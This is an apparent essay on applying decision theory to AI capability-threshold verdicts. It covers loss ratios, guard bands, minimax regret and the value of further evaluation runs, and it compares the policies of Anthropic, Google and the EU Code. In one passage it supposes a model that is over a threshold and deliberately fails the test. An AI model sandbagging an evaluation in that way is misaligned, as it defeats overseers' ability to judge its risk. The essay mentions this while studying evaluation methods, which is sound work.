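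The loss from a false clearance is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus what the developer saved by not applying them. To estimate the harm, the developer multiplies the damage an attack would do by the extra probability of an attack. Google's list of considerations for judging the risk that remains after safeguards also works as a checklist for estimating that probability. It includes how likely misuse is, how widely the company will deploy the model, how often similar incidents have happened and what other public models can already do.

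Write *H* for the expected harm from an unguarded model just above the threshold, *e* for the share of it that safeguards would prevent, and *S* for the full cost of the safeguards. Then:

Loss from a false alarm = *S*

Loss from a false clearance = *e* × *H* − *S*

Loss ratio = (*e* × *H* / *S*) − 1

With this ratio, the break-even probability becomes *S* / (*e* × *H*), the cost of the safeguards divided by the harm they would prevent.

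Here is an example with invented figures. Over the six months until the next full assessment, the safeguards cost $10 million: $4 million in staff and computing, $5 million in benefits that legitimate users lose, and $1 million from a short delay. An unguarded model just over the threshold raises the probability of a major attack during that period by 0.7 percentage points. The attack would do $30 billion of damage, and the safeguards would stop it. The expected harm is then $210 million. Subtracting the $10 million saved by not using the safeguards leaves a loss from a false clearance of $200 million, so the ratio of that loss to the cost of the safeguards is 20.

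The 0.7-point figure is the least certain of these inputs. If the real figure is three times as high, the ratio is 62, the guard band is 10.7 points, and the decision limit is 39.3%. If it is a third as high, the ratio is 6, the guard band is 5.3 points, and the decision limit is 44.7%. A ninefold range in this input moves the decision limit by only 5.4 points.

Some of the formula's consequences are easy to get backwards. Halving the cost of the safeguards widens the guard band to 9.9 points, because a false alarm then causes a smaller loss. Safeguards that stop only half the harm narrow it to 6.5 points, because wrongly clearing a model then forgoes less protection. If the safeguards cost more than the harm they would prevent, the ratio is negative, and applying them is not worthwhile even for a model that has certainly crossed the threshold. In that case, either the threshold is in the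 wrong place or the developer needs better safeguards.

Choosing the baseline against which harm is measured gives a developer a lot of room to reach a convenient answer. Google reasons that if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. But if several developers reason this way about one another, each can find its own contribution small while the combined risk is large. Anthropic's current policy, dated July 2026, commits the company to acknowledging significant absolute risks even where its own contribution may be limited. If a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report supporting that decision.

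The loss from delay is just as hard to estimate. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. On that view, delay reduces safety as well as revenue, so *S* is larger and the guard band narrower. The argument may be right, but any developer can make it about any delay, and outsiders can't easily check the figure.

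### The guard band needs only the ratio

Since only the ratio of the two losses matters, a developer who can't put a figure on the loss from a false clearance can instead judge that it is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The table uses the example's 100 runs and flat prior. Its last column gives roughly how many runs are needed for a score of 42% to be low enough to clear the model.

| Loss ratio | Break-even probability | Guard band (points) | Decision limit | Runs needed to clear a model at 42% |
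|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% | any number |
| 5 | 16.7% | 4.8 | 45.2% | 40 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 110 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 11.7 | 38.3% | 210 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 15.5 | 34.5% | 370 |

When the ratio rises from 5 to 1,000, the guard band only slightly more than triples, because the tails of a bell curve thin out so quickly that moving the limit a few points further from the threshold cuts the crossing probability tenfold. Even a ratio of 1 million gives a guard band of just under 24 points, so a model scoring 26% would still pass.

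That holds only if nothing but sampling error can make the score misleading. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the testers failed to draw out the model's ability, in which case the score is worthless and the model is equally likely to be above or below the threshold. The crossing probability then can't fall below 1%, however low the score. At a ratio of 20 this hardly matters, because the guard band grows only from 8.3 to 8.8 points. At a ratio of 100, where the break-even probability is just under 1%, no score is low enough to clear the model. A developer who believes the ratio is that high should work on elicitation before running the same test more times.

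### The ratios behind AI policies

Developers and regulators have written margins into their policies without deriving them from losses. One can work back to the loss ratio a policy implies, as with the testing laboratories' limits, only if the policy contains a probability or a margin that converts into one. The two Anthropic policies, the EU's Code of Practice and Google's framework do not state a loss ratio.

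Under its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, Anthropic had to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. This burden of proof implies that Anthropic thought a false clearance was the worse error, but the policy didn't quantify "sufficiently". Its test for a full assessment was slightly more informative, because it required that the model be "unlikely" to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques for enhancing it. If "unlikely" means a probability below 20%, the loss ratio is at least 4, and if it means below 5%, the ratio is at least 19. Anthropic also expected that it might apply safeguards for a substantial period to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold, because it could not rule the risk out. That suggests a ratio well above 4.

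Anthropic's original 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was too immature for confident predictions about the right buffer. Converting the buffer into a loss ratio requires the same science. If a sixfold increase in effective compute raised the success rate in the running example by 5 points, the buffer would be one standard error wide and imply a ratio of about 5. If it raised the rate by 15 points, the implied ratio would be about 740.

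The current policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and explain in it whether the benefits justify the risks. This is an expected-loss comparison in words, with no prescribed figures for either side, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The threshold for automated AI research gives a small clue to how they might weigh the errors. A doubling in the pace of AI progress counts towards it if automation is a "plausible" cause of much of the increase, which is a lower bar than "probable". Anyone who considers 10% plausible is in effect treating a missed crossing of the threshold as about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

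The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include an "appropriate" safety margin that allows for growth in a model's abilities after the assessment, errors such as weak elicitation, and safeguards that fail.

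Combining all this in one margin makes it hard to infer the ratio from the margin. A provider with a 10-point margin in the running example appears to have a ratio of about 43. But if 4 of those points cover expected growth, the other 6 imply a ratio below 8. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office details of their margins, and this breakdown would be worth asking for. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk. An estimate in percentages and euros would supply *H*, though a label such as "moderate" also satisfies the requirement. The estimate doesn't cover *S*.

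Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually but not always includes safeguards. The loss from a false alert can therefore be fairly small. If it were a tenth of the loss from a false alarm in the example, and the loss from a missed alert were still 20 units, the ratio would be 200 and the alert threshold would belong at about 37%. Google may also move the alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the threshold was badly placed, but a threshold that the company can move after seeing the score offers little protection against wishful thinking.

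Google weighs harm against the burden of security when it recommends security levels, though without numbers. It thinks the burden on innovation probably makes the higher levels unwarranted for models that could greatly assist cyber attacks, partly because defenders can use automation too. It recommends much stronger security for models that could replace any of its own AI research teams, even though this would substantially hinder innovation. Google evidently expects the theft of such a model to do far more harm relative to the burden of preventing it.

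### Why someone has to choose

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that better science alone can't fill in the missing ratios. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Since the seriousness of a mistake is partly an ethical matter, Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments in the course of doing science.

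Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. For a capability threshold, the evaluator would report a crossing probability of 5.5%, and someone with the authority to set the loss ratio would supply it. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He would say that the evaluator must accept that 5.5% is the right figure before reporting it, which raises the same question again.

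The running example partly supports Rudner. Changing the prior moved the crossing probability from 1.8% to 11%, so an evaluator who knows the ratio can choose the verdict by choosing the prior. Separating the two jobs still seems worthwhile because it lets outsiders challenge the prior and the ratio individually.

Critics who call the choice of ratio political are therefore right. Schuett and colleagues found that experts generally agree that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but have no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold. Under the EU Code, providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that providers must at least define their criteria beforehand, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a deployment decision. A calculation can reduce the political question to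 a number that people can argue about without knowing any statistics, but it can't make the ratio legitimate.

### Invented numbers and catastrophic ones

A more practical objection is that the numbers are made up. Experts in the survey generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and the $30 billion attack example above shows how easily invented inputs produce a precise-looking answer. But a developer who refuses to state a ratio still uses one, because every decision limit implies one.

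The developer also needs the exact figure less often than the objection implies. At a score of 42%, the two verdicts are equally good if the loss ratio is about 17, so the developer needs to decide only whether a false clearance is more or less than 17 times as bad as a false alarm. If everyone puts the ratio between 5 and 100, they will all clear a model that scores below 38.3% and apply safeguards to one that scores above 45.2%. Between those scores, the verdict depends on which ratio they use, and the calculation won't settle that disagreement.

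The loss in the table for a false clearance is the expected harm from a model just over the threshold. If a false clearance raises the probability of a disaster by 1 in 50,000, and the disaster would mean a loss of 1 million units, it contributes 20 units to that figure. Some people argue that if a false clearance could lead to millions of deaths, no loss from safeguards can compare, and a developer should never clear anything. They are confusing the size of the worst outcome with the expected harm.

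That answer is limited, because nobody can reliably estimate a probability of 1 in 50,000 for an event without precedent. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If the loss is infinite, the calculation can't rank the options. Clearing a model then has an infinite expected loss if there is any chance that it is over the threshold, and so does guarding it if there is also any chance that the safeguards will fail. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's argument about delay believes that caution can make a catastrophe more likely too, so they have to divide one enormous, speculative loss by another.

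### When the developer does not bear the harm

The table counts losses to everyone, but whoever makes the decision may not. A developer pays much of the cost of a false alarm, in staff, computing and lost sales, whereas most of the harm from a false clearance would fall on other people. Suppose the developer bears the whole loss from a false alarm and a tenth of the loss from a false clearance. Its private loss ratio is then 2, and the decision limit that minimizes its own expected loss is 47.8%. For society, clearing a model at that score has an expected loss 6 units higher than applying the safeguards.

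Anthropic has acknowledged an incentive of this kind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which encouraged it not to declare thresholds crossed. The rewritten policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. Lowering the stakes may well lead to more honest verdicts, but it also reduces protection when a model really has crossed a threshold.

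One remedy is for someone else to set or check the ratio. Anthropic's rules require an external review only if a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. Williams and Freund, writing before the Trust gained that power, said that Anthropic would in effect be judging its own work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes Google for still relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

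Outsiders have biases too. A regulator who would take the blame for a disaster but loses nothing when a filter blocks a vaccine researcher has a reason to set the ratio too high. If the developer and the regulator both write down their loss tables, each can at least point out what the other has left out.

### Minimax and minimax regret

Unlike the expected-loss rule, minimax doesn't need a crossing probability. It selects the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the full losses behind the example's loss table, the worst outcome of clearing the model is 21 units of harm, and the worst outcome of treating it as crossed is 1 unit for safeguards. Minimax therefore selects the safeguards. It would also select them for a model that had failed all 100 runs, because in this form it doesn't use the test results.

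Minimax can also give weight to losses that the verdict doesn't affect. Suppose the capability is finding flaws in software. If the model is below the threshold, other attackers will do 30 units of damage, whatever the verdict, that a stronger model would have helped defenders prevent. The worst outcome of clearing the model is then 30 units and the worst outcome of treating the threshold as crossed is 31, so the minimax choice is to clear the model. This saves 1 unit if the model is below the threshold but risks 21 units of preventable harm if it is above.

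Minimax regret, a rule usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, avoids this problem. The regret of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action for the same true state, so the 30 units cancel out. The entries in the example's loss table are already regrets. The greatest regret is 20 units for clearing and 1 unit for treating the threshold as crossed, so the developer applies the safeguards.

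A developer can take the test into account by using minimax regret to choose a decision limit before the runs. Each limit gives an average regret over many batches for every possible true score, and the best limit is the one whose highest average regret is lowest. With fixed losses, that maximum occurs right at the threshold. Let *q* be the probability that a model at the threshold scores below the limit. The average regret is 20 × *q* if the model's true score is barely above the threshold and 1 − *q* if it is barely below. Raising the limit increases the first and decreases the second, so the maximum is lowest when they are equal, at *q* = 1/21.

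This puts the limit 1.67 standard errors below the threshold, at 41.7%, the same as with a flat prior. The model at 42% again narrowly fails to clear. The same guard band now follows without any prior, which is reassuring for anyone who distrusts the flat one.

The rule is nevertheless a poor guide to whether the test was worth running. Its greatest average regret is 0.95 units, barely less than the 1 unit the developer would risk by treating every model as crossed without testing. The developer could get the same 0.95 without the test by clearing one model in 21 at random. The figures are this close because the worst case is a model at the threshold, where no test can distinguish the two sides.

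The test becomes valuable again if losses grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold. The best guard band under minimax regret is then about 5.5 points, close to the 5.8 points found with a flat prior. With that band, the greatest average regret is 2.8 units, where one unit is the loss from a false alarm on a model one point below the threshold. Treating every model as having crossed the threshold would risk a regret of up to 50 units.

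Minimax and minimax regret both still require the developer to judge losses. To choose between two verdicts with minimax, the developer has to at least rank their worst outcomes. Minimax regret requires knowing how much the losses differ, and setting a decision limit with it requires the loss ratio and the standard error, as it does with the expected-loss rule.

Both rules also need a list of possible situations, and the decision can depend heavily on what the list includes. If it includes a model that is over the threshold and deliberately fails the test, no score can rule out the worst case, so both rules lead to safeguards every time. A developer can avoid that result by leaving such a model off the list, but that amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

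## What another batch of evaluation runs is worth

Minimax regret gives a sensible decision limit, but it assigns almost no value to the test behind that limit. A developer deciding whether to pay for more runs needs to average over the situations it thinks likely, and so must return to the crossing probability. In the running example, a score of 42% over 100 runs was narrowly too high to clear the model, and more runs might reverse that decision.

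The method for estimating the value of another batch of evaluation runs comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). It is called preposterior analysis because the analyst works out what the posterior might look like before collecting any data.

### The ceiling

The value of perfect information is the expected loss a developer would avoid by learning the true score exactly before deciding. Correct verdicts have zero loss in the example's table, so this value equals the expected loss of the best verdict available now. That verdict is to apply the safeguards, and its expected loss is about 0.95 units.

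In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) calculate such figures differently, starting from the observation that information has value only if it changes the decision. The developer has a 94.5% chance of learning that the model is below the threshold, in which case it would drop the safeguards and save 1 unit. Otherwise it would learn that the model is above the threshold, keep the safeguards and save nothing. The average saving is again 0.945 units.

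With the invented dollar figures used earlier, one unit is $10 million, so an evaluation programme aimed at this verdict alone is worth at most about $9.5 million. If such a programme costs more, the developer can reject it without further calculation.

### Pricing 100 more runs

Real tests leave some uncertainty. The value of sample information is the expected loss avoided by seeing the results of a given further test before deciding. To calculate it for another 100 runs, the developer first predicts the possible results. The new batch will probably score around 42%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. This is the square root of 5² + 5², since uncertainty about the true score and the scatter of the new batch each have a standard deviation of 5 points.

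The next step is to find the best verdict after each possible result. Since the batches are the same size, the pooled score is the average of their scores. Its standard error is 3.5 points, so the guard band shrinks to 5.9 points and the decision limit rises to 44.1%.

| New batch's score | Pooled score | Crossing probability | Loss from clearing | Loss from treating as crossed | Better verdict |
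|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 40% | 0.2% | 0.05 | 1.00 | Clear |
| 42% | 42% | 1.2% | 0.24 | 0.99 | Clear |
| 46% | 44% | 4.5% | 0.90 | 0.96 | Clear |
| 50% | 46% | 12.9% | 2.58 | 0.87 | Treat as crossed |
| 54% | 48% | 28.6% | 5.72 | 0.71 | Treat as crossed |

The developer will clear the model if the new batch has 46 successes or fewer, and the chance of that is about 72%. A second batch that scores the same as the first is enough to clear the model, because the same score from twice as many runs is stronger evidence.

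The developer then takes the smaller expected loss in each row, does the same for every other possible result, and averages these losses according to how probable the results are. The average is 0.374 units. Subtracting it from the loss of deciding now gives the value of the batch:

Value of 100 more runs = 0.945 − 0.374 ≈ 0.57

Another batch of runs reduces the total expected loss but doesn't benefit everyone. If the developer decides now, it will apply safeguards, so a false clearance is impossible. After the extra runs, there is a 0.7% chance that it clears a model whose true score is above the threshold, which adds about 0.15 units to the expected loss. The chance of a false alarm falls from 94.5% to 23%, which saves 0.72 units. People who would suffer from a dangerous model but don't pay for the safeguards therefore have a reason to oppose the extra runs. If the developer were about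 to clear the model, further testing would benefit them.

### How many runs to buy

Suppose each run costs 0.001 units, or $10,000 in the dollar example. That is expensive for a multiple-choice question but plausible for a long task that an expert has to grade.

| Extra runs | New decision limit | Chance of clearing | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42.5% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.025 | 0.30 |
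| 50 | 43.2% | 66% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 44.1% | 72% | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 45.2% | 78% | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 46.3% | 83% | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Jackson and colleagues call the last column the expected net benefit of sampling, and the best batch is the one that maximises it. Here the maximum is 0.49 units, at around 160 runs. Any batch of between 100 and 200 runs comes within 0.02 units of that, so the exact number matters little. The first 25 runs are worth an average of 0.013 units each, 13 times their cost. Going from 200 runs to 400 adds only 0.0004 units per extra run, less than half the cost.

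Cheaper runs justify larger batches, but not in proportion. If a run cost a tenth as much, the best batch would grow less than fivefold, to about 740 runs.

The loss ratio matters more here than it did for the guard band. With a ratio of 5, the developer would already have cleared the model at 42%. Perfect information would be worth 0.27 units and the 100 runs only 0.09, slightly less than their cost. With a ratio of 100, the same runs would be worth 0.35 units, less than at a ratio of 20, because clearance would require evidence so strong that the extra batch would produce it less than half the time.

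A batch of runs is worth less the longer it takes. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) points out that patients treated while a trial is still running can't benefit from its findings, so a slow trial is worth less than the usual formula implies. The same reasoning applies to testing for a threshold verdict that will stand for only six months. If the extra 100 runs take a month and losses build up evenly, the result can improve only the remaining five months, and the value of the batch falls from 0.57 to about 0.48 units. A developer who can finish in a week loses almost none of that value, which is a good argument for paying for faster evaluations.

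Metrologists find the same optimum by minimising total cost instead of maximising benefits minus costs. Pendrill (2010), in *Optimised uncertainty and cost operating characteristics*, defines the overall cost of a conformity test as the cost of testing plus the cost of the remaining wrong decisions. More precise measurement raises the cost of testing and lowers the cost of wrong decisions, so the total is lowest at some intermediate level of measurement effort. Pendrill calls this approach "optimized uncertainty" and applies it to the gaps around car doors and other closure panels, where a wrong decision results in a dissatisfied customer.

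The analytical chemist Michael Thompson and the statistician Tom Fearn had already applied the idea to chemical laboratories. They defined a measurement as fit for purpose when its uncertainty minimises the expected total cost of the analysis and any resulting mistakes. With Fisher and Ellison, they developed this definition into a formal decision problem in *A decision-theory approach to fitness for purpose in analytical measurement* (2002).

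In the running example, the total starts at 0.95 units with no further runs, falls to about 0.46 at 160 runs, and rises to 0.58 at 400. At the minimum, the pooled score has a standard error of 3.1 points. By this reasoning, the right standard error depends on the losses, the price of a run and how close the score is to the limit, so no single value suits every evaluation. Evaluators, however, often choose the number of runs to get error bars of a respectable width or to match an earlier report.

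### When more runs are worth nothing

The 100 runs are worth so much in this example because the model's first score is very close to the decision limit. The next table shows their worth for other first scores, with the standard error still at 5 points.

| First score | Best verdict now | Value of perfect information | Value of 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Clear | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 38% | Clear | 0.16 | 0.06 |
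| 41.7% | Either | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 42% | Treat as crossed | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 46% | Treat as crossed | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 50% | Treat as crossed | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 54% | Treat as crossed | 0.21 | 0.001 |

The value of another batch peaks at the decision limit of 41.7% and falls on either side. At the limit, the two verdicts have the same expected loss, so even modest evidence settles which is better. If the batch costs 0.1 units, it is worth running only if the first score was between roughly 39% and 47%.

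The value of a second batch peaks away from the threshold, even though uncertainty about which side the model is on is greatest there. A model that scores exactly 50% is as likely to be above the threshold as below it, but with a loss ratio of 20 the developer should clearly apply the safeguards. The model would have to score about 38% or less on the second batch to reverse that decision, and the chance of that is under 5%. Perfect information would still be worth half a unit to this developer, because half the time it would show that the safeguards are unnecessary. One hundred runs would rarely show that, so they are worth only about a twentieth as much. A low value of perfect information can rule tests out, but a high value doesn't mean that any affordable test is worthwhile.

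A batch of runs that is too small to change the decision is worth nothing, unless someone wants the runs for another purpose. Suppose the developer has seen 46 successes in 100 runs and is considering 9 more. Even if the model failed all 9, its pooled score would be 42.2%, the crossing probability would still be over 5%, and the developer would still apply the safeguards. Ten failures in a row would be just enough to change the decision. The chance of that is about 1 in 340, so a batch of 10 is worth 0.0002 units.

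After the same first score, a batch of 25 runs is worth about 0.02 units, slightly less than it costs, while 100 runs are worth 0.19 and 200 are worth 0.32, both well above their cost. A developer who considered only the batch of 25 would wrongly conclude that further testing isn't worth its cost.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. Under certain conditions, the first tiny amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If more information is worth anything, its value must therefore show increasing returns over some range, unlike most goods, which are worth less per unit the more one has. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are only a few actions to choose from, each is the best choice over a range of beliefs. If the decision maker's belief starts inside such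 a range, information that barely moves the belief leaves it in that range, so the action doesn't change.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extend the theorem and explain that it implies nobody buys a small quantity of information. As the price falls, the amount people buy jumps from nothing to a substantial quantity.

The theorem's conditions don't always hold. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples of how it can fail, the decision maker starts out indifferent between the available actions, so even slight evidence is useful. The model at 42% is nearly in that position. One more failure would lower its crossing probability to just under the break-even level, and the developer would clear the model. By the exact calculation, that one run is worth a little over 0.01 units, more than ten times its cost.

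Measuring information by the number of independent observations can also avoid the problem. Economists have built models with normally distributed observations in which each observation is worth less than the last from the start. Chade and Schlee doubt that this holds generally, since they also construct a case in which each additional observation is worth more than the one before. However, they cite Moscarini and Smith's result that the marginal value of observations eventually falls. A developer should therefore estimate the value of several batch sizes, including some large ones, before deciding that none is worth running.

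Whitmeyer shows that whether a small amount of information has value depends on how one measures information. If the measure is the average change in belief that a test causes, and the decision maker can pick the most useful test of each size, then even a small amount has positive value. The best small test usually reveals very little but occasionally changes beliefs enough to matter. Nine more runs of the same tasks are not a test of this kind, which is one reason to consider other tests.

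### When there is no formula

The figures so far rely on normal distributions, independent runs and a simple loss table. Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues (2023) note in *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* that exact formulas for the value of a sample are rare, and quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that the question of sample size "is embarrassingly difficult to answer".

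The value of more runs does have a formula when the goal is to estimate a success rate and the loss grows with the square of the error. In that case, *n* more runs provide a share *n* / (*n* + *w*) of the value of perfect information, where *w* is the weight of the existing evidence, measured in runs. In the example *w* is 102, so 25 more runs would give 20% of that value and 400 would give 80%. For the threshold verdict, the first 25 runs already give 35% of the value of perfect information because the model is so close to the decision limit, but by 400 runs the share is almost the same as for estimating the success rate.

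Simulation works for almost any set of assumptions. To price the 100 extra runs, the developer can follow these steps:

1. Draw a true score at random from the current posterior, which in the example is the beta distribution with parameters 43 and 59.
2. Simulate 100 runs of a model with that true score, and note the number of successes.
3. Record the loss that each verdict would cause, given the true score drawn in step 1.
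4. Repeat this many thousands of times, and sort the results by the number of successes.
5. For each number of successes, average the recorded losses of each verdict and keep the smaller average.
6. Average these smaller losses over all the simulated batches, and subtract the result from the expected loss of deciding now.

The developer has to choose the verdict in step 5 from the successes alone. An easy coding mistake is to choose it from the true score drawn in step 1, which would give the value of perfect information instead.

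Sorting works here because a batch has only 101 possible results. A test that produces several scores at once may never give the same result twice, so there are no repeated results to average over. The standard solution is to run a second simulation inside the first, drawing a fresh sample from the posterior for each simulated dataset. According to Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, only a small number of published studies had done this because it takes so much computing. They replace the inner simulation with a regression, in which the analyst fits a flexible curve that predicts the loss of each verdict from a summary of the simulated data. The fitted values serve as the expected losses in step 5. Jackson and colleagues provide free software for this, with a built-in option for tests that count successes. They advise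 checking the answer with more than one kind of curve, since no regression method is reliable in every case.

Simulation makes it easy to include problems that formulas leave out. One such problem is the 2% chance, assumed earlier, that poor elicitation has made the score worthless. In that case, another 100 runs with the same elicitation would be worthless too. Including this possibility reduces the value of the batch from 0.57 units to about 0.43. As the developer's estimate of that chance rises above 2%, more runs of the same kind quickly stop being worth doing.

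### Should the uncertainty affect the verdict?

The analysis above separates choosing the best verdict on the evidence so far from deciding whether to gather more. The health economist Karl Claxton made this separation central to a well-known attack on significance testing, *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). He argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the highest expected net benefit (the value of the health gained minus the cost), whether or not its advantage is statistically significant, and that uncertainty should instead guide decisions about further research.

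*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) summarises the argument that the health service must choose one of the treatments and can't put off the choice. Keeping the old treatment because the new one failed a significance test is also a choice, and patients do worse on average if the new one has the higher expected benefit. It makes no difference which treatment is current practice.

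Dakin and Wordsworth, in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, describe a fertility trial in which insemination led to about six more live births per 100 women than doing nothing, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.09). Each extra birth cost £5,604, and surveys put the value of one at £10,000 or more, so by Claxton's rule the health service should offer the treatment. Someone who treated the insignificant difference as zero would reject the treatment as an added cost with no benefit, and would see almost no reason for more research. Dakin and Wordsworth calculate that, with each birth valued at £10,000, perfect information would be worth £11.4 million across the United Kingdom.

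In practice, England's health service doesn't seem to require statistical significance. *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis* reviewed 31 assessments by NICE, the body that decides which treatments the service should fund. NICE recommended infliximab for psoriasis although the probability that it was cost-effective was only 38%, and turned down pegaptanib for an eye disease at 58%. These decisions don't follow a 95% rule or even a 50% rule, which is what one would expect if NICE considers the size of the possible gains and losses as well as their probability.

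Claxton's argument applies to capability thresholds, but it does not imply that the developer should clear the model because its best estimate, 42%, is below 50%. In health economics, the net benefit usually rises steadily with the effect of the treatment, so only its average matters, and a pound lost counts the same whether the treatment was wrongly adopted or wrongly rejected. In the example's loss table, the loss jumps by 20 units at the threshold, so uncertainty affects the verdict through the crossing probability, without any significance test.

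Claxton's critics have focused on the assumption that the decision can't be deferred. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* lists three options for a promising but uncertain treatment: adopt it, adopt it and run a trial, or delay and run a trial. Delay can be best if adoption is expensive to reverse. Claxton later accepted much of this. In *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (2011), Claxton, Palmer and colleagues conclude that expected cost-effectiveness is necessary for approval but not sufficient. If approval would commit money that the health service can't recover, or would make the necessary research impossible, it may be better to restrict the treatment to patients in a trial.

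Dakin and Wordsworth describe a possible case, a trial of nasal steroids for children with glue ear. At £347 per extra child cured, the steroids looked like good value, but the probability that they increased the chance of a cure at all was at most 65%. Judged by quality of life instead, the steroids did slightly worse than a placebo in the same trial.

The most obvious AI equivalent is publishing a model's weights, which a developer can't take back. Suppose the model had scored 41%, just low enough for the developer to clear it. Clearing it immediately has an expected loss of 0.72 units. The developer could instead keep the safeguards on for a month while it does another 100 runs. The runs add 0.10 units of loss, a month of probably unnecessary safeguards adds about 0.16, and the expected loss after the test is at most 0.29. Waiting is therefore better, with a total expected loss of at most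 about 0.55, even though clearing is the better of the two verdicts on today's evidence. If the developer could withdraw the model later, it could clear it now and test it afterwards, and the case for waiting would be much weaker.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens suggested that decision rules like these are just significance tests under another name, because any yes-or-no decision has a cut-off that can be converted to a p-value. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, replied with the example of a company considering an innovation that costs $10,000. The company's prior for the benefit is centred on zero with a standard deviation of $100,000. If an experiment estimates the benefit with a standard error of $10,000, the company should adopt the innovation when the estimate is above $10,100. If the standard error is $100,000,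 the cut-off is $20,000. A rule requiring two standard errors would set these cut-offs at $20,000 and $200,000, and no fixed significance level reproduces the company's best rule for both experiments.

Gelman concedes that the two approaches coincide if the prior is flat and the loss depends only on whether the decision was right. The running example makes both assumptions, which is why its guard band is a fixed number of standard errors. Gelman finds such losses odd because a tiny gain then counts as much as an enormous one. The objection has less force for a model known to be close to the threshold, but it would be serious if the developer used the same table to estimate the value of testing models that might be far above it.

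Gelman also lists some reasonable arguments for keeping significance tests. The tests are standard, so other people can compare the results, and a Bayesian decision analysis has many settings that a researcher can get wrong or use to cheat. A developer that wants to clear its own model could choose a favourable prior, a low loss ratio and a high price per run to show that further testing isn't worthwhile.

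In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) uses this conflict of interest to give significance tests a new justification. In the model, a company profits from approval and knows more about its product than the regulator does. If the regulator commits in advance to a strict enough test, companies with bad products won't pay for a trial that they will probably fail. The right significance level is the cost of the trial divided by the company's benefit from approval, which is around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial.

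Evaluation runs are cheap by comparison. If clearance saves a developer 1 unit and 100 runs cost 0.1, the formula gives a level of 10%. The example's decision limit is stricter than that, since a model exactly on the threshold passes a batch of 100 runs only 4.8% of the time. But if the runs cost a tenth as much, the level falls to 1%, and testing would be worthwhile even for a developer who knew that its model was just over the threshold. Cheap runs therefore help developers find out whether a model is over the threshold, but they also make it cheaper to test one that is and hope it passes by luck.

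## Which further test to choose

Another 100 runs were worth 0.57 units, assuming that only sampling error could make the score misleading. Real scores are uncertain for other reasons too, and each kind of further test reduces only some of that uncertainty. A developer therefore has to work out where the uncertainty comes from before choosing a further test.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

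There are four main sources:

- Run-to-run noise: a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.
- Choice of tasks: an evaluation contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, and a different selection might have been easier or harder.
- Effort: the score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the ability, including how much computing power they allow for each task.
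- The gap between the test and the real world: success on the test tasks may not translate into real harm, or may understate it.

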